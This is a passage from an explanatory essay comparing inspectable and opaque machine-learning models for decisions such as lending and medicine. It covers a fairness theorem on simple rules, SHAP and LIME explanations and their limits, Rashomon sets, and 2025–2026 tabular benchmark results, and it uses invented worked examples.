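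The decision-maker scores the applicants and accepts them from the highest score down until it has filled its places. *Efficiency* is the average true value of the people accepted, and *equity* is the share of them who belong to D.

A *simple* rule divides applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the average true value of the people in it. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the others free, as in "clean payment record, anything else." At least one cell must contain people whose true values differ.

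The theorem also needs an assumption about disadvantage. For any two sets of features x and x′,

if f(x) > f(x′), then (share of population in A with x) / (share in D with x) > (share in A with x′) / (share in D with x′).

In other words, the ratio of A to D rises with each step up in true value. This holds in the following invented population of 200 loan applicants, where the ratios are 4, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25 from the highest true value to the lowest.

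| Clean payment record? | Savings? | Chance of repaying | People in A | People in D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 95% | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 75% | 30 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| No | No | 40% | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the lender asks only about payment records. The 100 people with clean records all get a score of 85%, their average, and the rest get 50%. The lender can afford 50 loans, so it picks 50 of those 100 at random. On average, 42.5 of these borrowers will repay and 15 will come from D.

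This rule gives a score of 85% to ten people in D who have both a clean record and savings, though their true chance of repaying is 95%. If the lender accepts those ten first and picks the other 40 at random from the remaining people with clean records, it can expect 43.1 repayments and 18.9 borrowers from D, which improves both efficiency and equity. With 100 loans to give, the two rules would accept the same people, so the new rule is never worse on either measure and is sometimes better on both.

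Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such an improvement exists for every simple rule, given their assumption about disadvantage and a technical one that rules out exact ties between averages. They look for people in D whom the rule undervalues, or people in A whom it overvalues, and move a few of them up or down the ranking. The hard part is showing that at least one such move always works.

### The incentive to use group membership

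Now suppose the lender cares only about repayment, still asks only about payment records, and learns which group each applicant belongs to. Among people with clean records, those in A repay 86.4% of the time and those in D 81.7%, because more of those in A have savings. The lender therefore gives all 50 loans to people in A and none to people in D, which raises expected repayments from 42.5 to 43.2.

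If the lender had asked about savings, it would have learned nothing more from knowing the applicant's group. Dropping the question gave a lender with no prejudice a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens with any rule that ignores group membership and lumps together people of different true value. Adding group membership to such a rule always improves efficiency and reduces equity.

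They compare this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer ask used race to guess who had a record.

Group membership can even be more useful than a real qualification. In another of their examples, an applicant is qualified if they have at least two of three traits. Each person in A has a 90% chance of having each trait, and each person in D has a 10% chance. An employer that wants to hire half the applicants and can check only one thing does best by checking group membership. About 97% of the people in A are qualified, compared with 91% of the people who have any given trait.

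### What the theorem supports

A fourth rule for giving out the 50 loans is to use both features and rank everyone by their true chance of repaying.

| Rule | Expected repayments | Expected borrowers from D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record only | 42.5 | 15 |
| Payment record, but the ten best applicants in D go first | 43.1 | 18.9 |
| Payment record and group | 43.2 | 0 |
| Payment record and savings | 47.5 | 10 |

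The most accurate rule gives fewer loans to D than the simplest one does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same thing in one of their examples, so they don't claim that ranking by true value is always more equitable than a simple rule. Their theorem guarantees only that *some* more complex rule is both more accurate and more equitable. A lender that replaces its scorecard with boosted trees may not get that rule, and there is evidence from credit that more complex models can widen disparities.

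The rule that does improve both measures ranks people in D above people in A with identical features. If the groups are races, the law may well forbid this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups could instead reflect where people live or went to school, which admissions officers often consider already, and that lawmakers should know what is lost by forbidding such a rule. This is fair, but many deployers still can't use the improvement the proof constructs.

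That rule is also readable, and a loan officer could apply it by hand. It has three lines: accept people in D with a clean record and savings, then everyone else with a clean record, then the rest. It isn't "simple" in the theorem's sense, because you can't define the group in the second line by fixing some features and leaving the others free. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep relevant information, but only a weak reason to choose a model that nobody can read.

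The assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average for D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a case where A's average value is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D does better both among people who have the most important feature and among people who lack it. In that case, a rule that uses the feature and group membership can't be improved on both measures. To check the assumption, a lender would have to know the true value of every combination of features.

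### Which inspectable models it covers

A short decision tree meets the definition of a simple rule if each final branch gives the average outcome for the people who reach it. So does a table that keeps two or three variables and lists the average outcome for each combination.

Rule lists, such as the one Rudin proposed as an alternative to COMPAS, may not meet the theorem's condition, because each rule applies only to people whom the earlier rules missed. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to any rule that ignores group membership and gives some people of different true value the same score, equal to their average. When the groups are defined by race, this covers a rule list that doesn't use race and in which each rule gives the average outcome for the people it applies to. It also covers a points score whose table shows the actual default rate for each total. If the risks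 come from a formula instead, they may differ from the actual rates, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, because they can give almost every applicant a different score, and the average value of the people who get a particular score may differ from that score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such models. For the same reasons, the theorem doesn't cover logistic regression or additive models such as the EBM, so it doesn't count against the inspectable model that beat XGBoost on the Lending Club data.

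Opaque models have the same underlying problem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that machine-learning software is designed to ignore weak patterns to avoid mistaking noise for signal, and that collecting more variables costs money. A lender whose form doesn't ask about savings will undervalue the same ten people in D, whichever model it uses, unless something else on the form reveals that they have savings.

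## Whether explanations added afterwards can replace inspection

The third view is that a deployer can keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain its decisions. If people could learn as much from these post-hoc explanations as from inspection, nobody would need to accept a weaker model. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, work on any model because they only need to run it on chosen inputs and record the outputs.

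### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and one applicant's prediction among the inputs. Take an invented model with two inputs:

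| Missed a payment? | Using more than 80% of credit? | Risk of default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% |

If equal numbers of applicants fall in each row, the average prediction is 35%. The model predicts a risk of 80% for an applicant in the last row, so SHAP divides the difference of 45 percentage points among the features.

SHAP does this by revealing the inputs one at a time. People who missed a payment have an average risk of 55%, so revealing the missed payment first adds 20 points to the starting 35%, and revealing the credit use then adds 25. In the other order, credit use adds 15 points and the missed payment adds 30. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 25 points to the missed payment and 20 to credit use. Adding these to the starting 35% gives the prediction of 80%.

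For any number of inputs M, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction for people who share the applicant's values on S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so the software usually estimates the sum. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

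Those properties don't stop people from misreading the result. The applicant might conclude that reducing their credit use would lower their risk by 20 points, to 60%. It would actually fall by 50 points, to 30%, which is low enough for a loan if the cutoff is 40%. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, not with the same person after a change. An applicant can also overestimate the benefit of a change. If either problem alone were enough for a 60% risk, SHAP would attribute the increase equally to both, and an applicant who fixed only one of them would gain nothing.

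Two lenders could also run SHAP on the same model and report different reasons, because there is more than one way to handle correlated inputs. Suppose a model uses only missed payments, giving a 50% risk to the half of applicants who have missed one and 10% to the rest. Suppose also that 80% of people who missed a payment use most of their credit, compared with 20% of the others. Learning only that someone uses most of their credit then raises their expected risk from the 30% average to 42%. For an applicant who has missed a payment and uses most of their credit, the formula attributes 6 of the 20 points above average to credit use, though the model doesn't use that input. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and attributes none of the 20 points to credit use.

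### How LIME fits a small model around one case

LIME is a year older. To explain one prediction, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the case, run the opaque model on each, and fit a short linear model to the results. The fit minimises

Σ weight of copy × (opaque model's prediction − linear model's prediction)²

Copies further from the original case get less weight, and a setting controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the two-input example, the linear model adds 30 points for high credit use if the setting weights all four rows equally, but 50 if it gives almost no weight to the row that differs from the applicant on both inputs. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing such settings by rule of thumb.

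### What an explanation leaves out

Rudin's objection that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model applies to both methods. Ribeiro and colleagues largely accept it and aim only for an explanation that is accurate close to the case in question. An incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, a lender can tell an applicant that the model would have put their risk at 30% if they had used less credit, and can check this by running the model. But the applicant doesn't know what the explanation omits.

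*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) says that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding". Doctors think they understand the model better, but the stated reasons may have no causal connection to the prediction. Changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different explanation. When a device makes a mistake, an inaccurate account of how it works can mislead investigators, especially if the device has several opaque parts.

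Requiring explanations would also force developers to avoid models that are hard to approximate, which may be the most accurate ones for images and genetic data. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials, and let users change the inputs to see how the output changes.

They choose between accuracy and inspection case by case. For a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, they put accuracy first. For a model that rations dialysis machines according to predicted kidney damage, they want an inspectable one even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. They don't think an explanation added afterwards is an adequate substitute for inspection in either case.

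### Conflicting and misleading explanations

Suppose SHAP lists missed payments, credit use and income as the three main inputs behind a refusal, while LIME lists credit use, income and time in the current job. The two explanations share two of their top three inputs, so their agreement is two thirds on a measure that Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Other measures check whether the inputs come in the same order and push the prediction in the same direction. The team compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, whatever the type of model.

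The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often met conflicting explanations. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one explanation method treated a bankruptcy as a factor for refusal and another treated it as a factor against. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online. In 86% of responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

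These samples are small, and some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. But a lender that must give its main reasons for a refusal can choose whichever list is more convenient. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP to make an unfair model look fair.

An explanation can look sensible and still mislead, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) supports these methods but also describes the evidence against them. In one study it cites, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained neural networks. A later study by Adebayo found that explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them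 as a safety check.

### Whether the decision was wrong

A refused loan applicant may care less about how the model works than about whether it made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods cannot establish whether it did. They mostly use "mistake" to mean a decision that goes against the lender's own cutoff, given how likely people with the applicant's true details are to repay.

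Suppose a model refuses someone a loan, and an explanation shows that it would have approved a similar applicant earning $10 a month more. If the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. They prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a rule sufficient to determine the decision. If LIME indicates that asking for a bigger loan improves the chance of approval, and its linear fit is good enough, some of the model's probabilities near the applicant must be wrong, but the refusal could still be correct.

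Even this weak conclusion holds only if common sense is right about the case. A lender may properly refuse someone aged 17 and accept an otherwise identical person aged 18. The paper discusses only one variant of SHAP, in a footnote, and judges it even less useful because it relies on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. Applicants could see the data held on them and run the model with corrected values. They could submit facts that the model ignores, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts. They could find out whether equally good models disagree about them. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model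 picked at random from them has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person, assuming the data are accurate.

An inspectable model wouldn't let applicant C, in the earlier invented example, prove that they would have repaid either, even though C could read every line of the points score. Inspection would let C argue that the rule itself is unreasonable, but that is a different complaint. So the paper is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone, but a weak one for inspectable models. Its proposals would work whether or not the model is inspectable, though training many models and answering applicants' queries would cost the lender money.

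### Why an approximation might be good enough

Hatherley had earlier argued for inspectable medical models, but he and his co-authors reply that an explanation can be useful without copying a model's workings. Scientists learn much from idealised models that are literally false. Doctors' accounts of their diagnoses often don't match how they actually reached them, yet colleagues rely on those accounts. Critics, they say, hold software to a stricter standard. On this view, a doctor who can predict how a model's output would change with the patient's details has a useful kind of understanding. Some experiments have found that explanations improve such predictions or the accuracy of diagnoses.

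The comparison with doctors is only partly fair, because colleagues can ask a doctor follow-up questions and hold the doctor responsible for the answers. A hospital can do something similar with an opaque model by changing the inputs and running it again, but the hospital has to know which changes to try.

Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish explaining an output from justifying a decision to act on it. A doctor can justify accepting a prediction by combining its explanation with the model's track record and what is known about its training data and the cases it handles badly. This is sensible, although most of the justification seems to come from the track record.

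Their own example shows how a good justification can mislead. A manager rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but the real reason is fear of losing influence. Money really is short, but a colleague who finds it will still be refused. A lender's stated reasons could mislead applicants in the same way. The defence therefore suits a doctor deciding whether to trust a scan better than an applicant deciding what to change. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations help, and they also want hospitals to train doctors and monitor models.

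### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how well explanations approximate a model by trying to rebuild its predictions from them. For SHAP, they calculate each input's contributions for a sample of training cases. For each input, they then sort the cases into 20 groups by that input's value and average its contributions within each group, which gives a curve. They predict a new case by reading its values off the curves and adding up the results. They fit only a constant, so a good score must come from the explanations.

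They did the same with LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction as one input changes and the others keep their values in the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in the prediction between neighbouring values of an input, which avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs.

The team trained four kinds of opaque model on each of 13 public datasets, which had between 270 and 8,192 cases: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated everything on 20 random splits into training and test data. AUC applies only to the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, which include breast cancer, diabetes, spam and wine quality.

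| Predictor | AUC on actual outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Opaque models, average of the four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The opaque models scored 0.017 higher than the additive model, and rebuilding them from SHAP explanations lowered their score by 0.022. Selbæk and Hammer think these results weigh somewhat against Rudin's position, though they don't claim to settle the debate. They argue that a deployer who keeps the opaque model and adds explanations gains accuracy and gives up little of what the additive model would have shown.

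That conclusion overstates how good the explanations are. Across all 13 datasets, the rebuilt SHAP predictors reproduced about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' outputs, and the LIME predictors reproduced 54%. Much of the missing variation comes from combinations of inputs, which also give the opaque model its advantage. The curves are therefore likely to be least informative about the people whom the opaque model treats differently than an additive model would. An additive model's curves omit nothing, because they are the model. On these datasets, a deployer could have had a complete description by accepting an AUC 0.017 lower.

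Selbæk and Hammer prove that when inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model. Explaining an opaque model with these curves then loses exactly as much information as replacing it with its best additive approximation. The lost information can still affect the opaque model's predictions, but people reading the curves never see it.

The 0.017 is also only a rough measure of the performance gap, because it compares an average of four opaque models with a single inspectable one. Little of the evidence concerns ethically loaded decisions, and the team excluded a credit dataset because most of its inputs had only two possible values, which makes it hard to tell the methods apart.

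Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge other limits. Their test measures how much information an explanation carries, not whether anyone can understand it, so an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and still be useless. The test gives no credit for describing combinations of inputs. They didn't check whether using more or fewer than 20 groups would change the results, and they dropped one dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for one model. They add that such a score can't show whether people can audit a model or contest its decisions. The score also averages over many cases, so it doesn't test the explanation any one applicant receives.

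The test does help with the disagreement problem, because it gives deployers a reason to prefer one method to another. SHAP did best on the real datasets, where inputs are correlated, but on artificial data with independent inputs it did slightly worse than partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged some explanations to see whether existing quality measures would give them worse scores. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on a few inputs scored the damaged version better about two thirds of the time.

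### Finding faults and ruling them out

Post-hoc explanations are most useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An engineer who sees this can check the data and fix the problem. If the explanation is wrong, the engineer has only wasted some time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, and Babic and colleagues do not object to researchers using them to generate hypotheses.

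Explanations can also help a deployer draft reasons for its decisions. Lenders need to do this well. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports a ruling that the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. SHAP can suggest which inputs to mention in a refusal, and the research group FinRegLab has tested how well lenders' tools do this. The lender should then change those inputs and rerun the model to check that the reasons it gives would have affected the decision.

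Explanations of an opaque model can't prove that a fault is absent, and the deployer has to suspect a problem before it can test for it. Suppose the model adds 40 percentage points to the risk of applicants who live in one postcode and have no credit history, and one applicant in a thousand fits that description. Averaged over everyone, the effect is 0.04 points, too small to notice on a curve. SHAP might reveal it for one of those applicants, but only if someone thought to look. In a points score with four questions, anyone can see that postcode isn't one of them. An additive model can contain such a combination only if it has a term for that pair, which a reviewer can find and plot.

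## How much accuracy inspectable models give up

A deployer that wants to rule out hidden faults by reading its model has to accept whatever accuracy the inspectable model loses. On tabular data, a well-tuned additive model usually has an AUC within a few thousandths of that of gradient-boosted trees, but the newest opaque models outperform both. On raw images and text, a model simple enough to read in full often can't do the task at all.

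### Why a simple model may do as well

Rudin's claim that the trade-off is often absent has a theory behind it. In the 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes, and the statistician Leo Breiman used the name for the way many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a family of models F as every model whose error on the training data is within a small margin θ of the best:

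Rashomon set = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ}

Suppose a lender could build 10,000 different points scores from its questions. The best one misclassifies 20% of past applicants, and θ is one percentage point. If 300 of the scores misclassify 21% or fewer, those 300 are the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio, the set's share of all 10,000 scores, is 3%.

A large set of similarly accurate models probably includes one with other properties the deployer wants, such as being short or never lowering someone's predicted risk because they missed another payment. Semenova and colleagues prove that such a set includes a simple model, but only by assuming, roughly, that simple models are close enough to complicated ones for any large set to include some.

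Finding the best short model can take an enormous amount of computing, so they also suggest first running several standard methods, which is easy. If these all do about equally well, the set of good models may be large and the search worthwhile. On all 52 public datasets the team tried, allowing deeper trees or more complicated equations at first lowered the best model's error and then made little difference, while good models became a smaller share of the family.

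*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why problems in which chance affects the outcome, such as predicting reoffending, tend to have large Rashomon ratios. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and noise flips each outcome with a probability of 20%, the model becomes wrong 26% of the time, and the variance of its error, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes a model's results on training data a worse guide to its results on new data. Analysts notice this when they test the model and switch to a simpler one, such as a shallower tree. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler family, so the Rashomon ratio is larger.

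The team proved that several kinds of noise raise the variance. It also showed on 19 datasets that simpler model families have larger Rashomon ratios, and proved this for decision trees under some assumptions. The team says it aimed to show that each step is reasonable in a natural setting, since proving them all for every situation would take volumes.

Noise also shrinks the performance gap directly. If a simpler model was wrong 15% of the time before the flips, it is wrong 29% of the time afterwards, and the gap between the two models falls from five percentage points to three. How a deployer should read the smaller gap depends on where the noise comes from. If it is real chance in people's lives, the simpler model does give up less accuracy. If it comes from clerks recording outcomes incorrectly, the simpler model's true error rate is still five points higher, even though the measured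 gap is only three.

### What the argument leaves open

None of this proves that a good inspectable model exists for a particular task. The proof's assumption is hard to check without doing much of the work of finding such a model. The set of near-best models also depends on which family of models someone searched. If the set is large for points scores, many of them are about as accurate as the best points score, but boosted trees might be more accurate than all of them.

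The quick check can fail in a similar way. If logistic regression, an EBM and XGBoost all score about the same, the lender may have reached the limit of what its data can predict, or all three methods may have missed a pattern that a fourth would find. A model in the set can also be less accurate than the best one. With a margin of one percentage point, a lender that processes 100,000 applications could make 1,000 more mistakes than it would with the best model. Results on other people's datasets only suggest what to expect, so a deployer has to build both kinds of model and compare them on its own data.

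### What the comparisons found

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study in which researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared simple and opaque models on nearly 100 classification datasets, in areas such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of the datasets, a simple model did as well as an opaque one. The simple models were short sets of rules or small linear models, chosen on the theory that people can follow only about seven rules. Additive models are more flexible and might have matched the opaque ones more often. On the remaining 30% or so, the simple model was less accurate, so a deployer can't assume that one will do as well as an opaque model on its own task.

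*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compares seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs in a wide search for good settings for each, it concludes that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This is a modest conclusion, because a strict trade-off would mean that the more readable model always performs worse, and a few ties would refute that.

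The comparison by Billa and colleagues covers far more data, with 16 methods on 216 datasets, but the team counts all of these methods as interpretable, so it can't measure the performance gap between interpretable models and others. It is more useful for choosing among inspectable models. EBMs did best at predicting quantities, such as a price, and had a slight lead on yes-or-no questions. Software that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary tree software.

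Some published comparisons are too favorable to the inspectable model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces figures in which the EBM has an AUC of 0.928 on income data and XGBoost 0.927, both score 0.981 on card fraud, and the EBM scores 0.898 on heart disease to XGBoost's 0.851. These figures come from the documentation of InterpretML, the software that includes the EBM. XGBoost also scored lower than logistic regression on the heart data, which suggests that nobody had tuned it for such a small dataset.

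TabArena is a fairer test. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They tried up to 200 settings for most methods, and the EBM's own developers supplied the range of settings for it. The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference in rating / 400))

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) gives the full rankings as of October 2026. On the 38 classification datasets, the tuned EBM is rated 1,268 and tuned XGBoost 1,340, so XGBoost should win on about 60% of them. On the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity, XGBoost leads by 317 points and should win 86% of the time. Loan defaults and hospital deaths are yes-or-no outcomes, so the smaller difference is usually the relevant one. A deployer that predicts the cost of a patient's care would probably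 give up more accuracy.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how small the model has to be. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of predicting high-ozone days from 72 measurements. Its software trains versions of XGBoost that differ in how many inputs they use and whether they may combine them. The AUC was 0.80 with one input, 0.84 with three and 0.88 with five. None of these three models combined inputs, so each was an additive model that could be plotted on a single page. Cutting the model from five inputs to one lowered the AUC by 0.08 here, far more than the usual difference between an EBM and XGBoost.

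### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have replaced gradient-boosted trees as the best opaque models for tables. They are neural networks that their developers train once, typically on a huge number of artificial datasets. A lender can give one a table of past applicants and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and get predictions without training anything on loans.

TabPFN is the best-known series. In the October 2026 rankings for all 51 datasets, the version from early 2025 is rated 1,246, about level with the tuned EBM at 1,220. That version could handle only 10,000 training examples, which lowers its rating. Later versions are rated higher, with TabPFN-2.5 (late 2025) at about 1,500, TabPFN-3 (May 2026) at 1,626, and TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859.

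Elo measures how often one method beats another, but not by how much. TabArena's other main measure is improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as

(method's error − best method's error) / method's error

averaged over the datasets. For yes-or-no questions, the error is 1 − AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90 and the best method has 0.92, the EBM's improvability is (0.10 − 0.08) / 0.10, or 20%.

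The table below gives both measures for the 38 classification datasets. Its last column converts improvability into AUC for a hypothetical task on which the EBM scores 0.90 and every method is as far from the best as it is on average.

| Method | Elo | Improvability | AUC on the imaginary task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, tuned | 1,027 | 33.1% | 0.884 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,268 | 22.7% | 0.900 |
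| XGBoost, tuned | 1,340 | 20.5% | 0.903 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 9.2% | 0.915 |
| LimiX-2 (another foundation model) | 1,929 | 4.1% | 0.919 |

The conversion is rough, since no real task is average and some datasets have more than two possible outcomes. But it suggests that an EBM scores about 0.003 lower than XGBoost and 0.015 to 0.02 lower than the best foundation models. On datasets that mix numbers and categories, the consultancy AIMultiple found similar gaps between foundation models and the best boosted trees, 0.021 on medium-sized datasets and 0.016 on large ones.

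A deployer that compares its EBM only with XGBoost will underestimate the performance gap. Similarly, pre-2025 findings that simple models matched the best opaque ones may no longer hold against the opaque models of 2026.

The gap may be smaller in ethically loaded decisions. TabArena leaves out datasets that raise obvious ethical concerns and those where the order of events matters. A lender trains a model on old loans and uses it on new ones, so TabArena would exclude its data. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, splits some of them by time or by group. It doesn't include an EBM, but TabPFN-3.5's expected share of wins over tuned XGBoost on classification falls from 95% on TabArena to 84% on BeyondArena. Data on loans and reoffending are also noisy, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their own foundation model may do worse on noisy data because its training leaves out artificial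 datasets whose outcomes are too hard to predict.

Foundation models are even harder to inspect than boosted trees, because the prediction for one applicant depends on both the network's weights (about 29 million in TabAbax) and the past applicants in the table. Foundation models may still help people build better inspectable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to choose which combinations of inputs an additive model should include.

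### Why averages mislead a deployer

Even with an average gap of 0.003, the two models may disagree badly about a few applicants while agreeing about almost everyone else.

Inspectable models lose the most accuracy where the effect of one input depends on another. *GAM(L)A* (2022) found that a plain additive model matched two methods that combine many trees, XGBoost and random forests, on one dataset because such interactions hardly mattered there. The additive model fell behind on Boston house prices, where interactions did matter.

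This problem may not lower AUC at all. In the earlier two-input example, the risk of default was 10% with neither high credit use nor a missed payment, 20% with high credit use alone, 30% with a missed payment alone and 80% with both. If the four groups are the same size, the best-fitting additive model without a term for the pair gives risks of 5%, 25%, 35% and 75%. It ranks the groups correctly, so its AUC is the same as that of a model that gives the true risks. But a lender that used it to decline anyone with a predicted risk of 33% or more would refuse everyone who had only missed a payment, a quarter of all applicants, although their true risk is 30%.

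An EBM can fix this by adding a term for the pair. Patterns that need three inputs at once are harder. The EBM software can include them, but as Liyanage and Thayasivam note, it doesn't show them in its overall picture of the model, so a reviewer could miss them.

Averages also hide errors at the top of the ranking, where many deployers make their decisions. A hospital with one free bed or one donated kidney needs to know only who comes first. Liyanage and Thayasivam's fraud data show that AUC can reveal little about such errors. Their test set had 71,202 card transactions, 123 of them fraudulent, and their first EBM missed 26 frauds. Tuning it to maximise AUC raised the score by 0.0003, but the tuned model missed 30 frauds and produced more false alarms. Another version raised AUC by 0.003 and missed only 18. Some of this is chance, because the counts come from a single test set with few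 frauds. But nearly all the pairs that AUC counts involve ordinary transactions that no one would investigate, so the score can barely move while the number of missed frauds changes by about a third.

The accuracy gap can also be large within a small group yet barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose 2,000 of a lender's 100,000 applicants have no credit history. The opaque model classifies 85% of them correctly and the inspectable one 70%, while the two are equally accurate for everyone else. Overall accuracy differs by only 0.3 percentage points, but all 300 extra mistakes fall on those 2,000 people. The inspectable model could just as easily be the more accurate one for such a group. A deployer can find out by comparing the two models' accuracy within each group it can identify, at the cutoff it will use.

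### Images and text

These comparisons all assume that each input means something by itself, as income does. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, and the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. The same pixel may be part of a tumour in one scan and background in the next. A points score or a set of curves for individual pixels would be readable but nearly useless. INSEAD Knowledge lists diagnosing disease from medical images and detecting toxic content among the tasks where an opaque model may be the only feasible option.

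For text, the loss in accuracy depends on the task. An additive model that counts words can sort messages by topic fairly well, and anyone can read its list of weights. But it must give "cancer, not infection" and "infection, not cancer" the same score, because they contain the same words. Decisions about patients or about people's speech often depend on distinctions like this.

Researchers have designed neural networks that people can partly inspect. A prototype model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. It might show that one area of a scan closely resembles an area from a past cancer patient's scan, then add up such resemblances using weights that a doctor can read. In a concept-bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates named features, such as narrowed joint space and bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and a short, readable model then makes the prediction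 from those features alone.

A concept-bottleneck model's accuracy depends on its list of named features. If the list covers everything relevant and the model detects each feature reliably, it can do about as well as an ordinary network. But if it needs three features and detects each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. A sign of disease missing from the list can't affect the prediction. Developers can often reduce this loss of accuracy by training both stages together, but the feature estimates may then carry extra information. For example, the difference between estimates of 0.71 and 0.74 for bone spurs might encode something unrelated to bone spurs, which would make the readable stage misleading.

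Neither design is fully inspectable, because an opaque network still measures the resemblances or detects the features. A doctor could confirm that the second stage gives bone spurs a sensible weight and still not know that the first stage was responding to the word "portable" on the image, as in Rudin's X-ray example. But the doctor can look at the X-ray, correct a feature that the network got wrong and see how the prediction changes. The hospital can also test each feature separately against its radiologists' judgement, which makes a faulty detector easier to find than in an ordinary network.

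## Credit decisions and the price lenders put on explanation

Loan data comes in tables, so a lender can nearly always build an inspectable model that works. The lender can also put a price on any accuracy it gives up, because misjudging borrowers costs it money.

### A price in basis points

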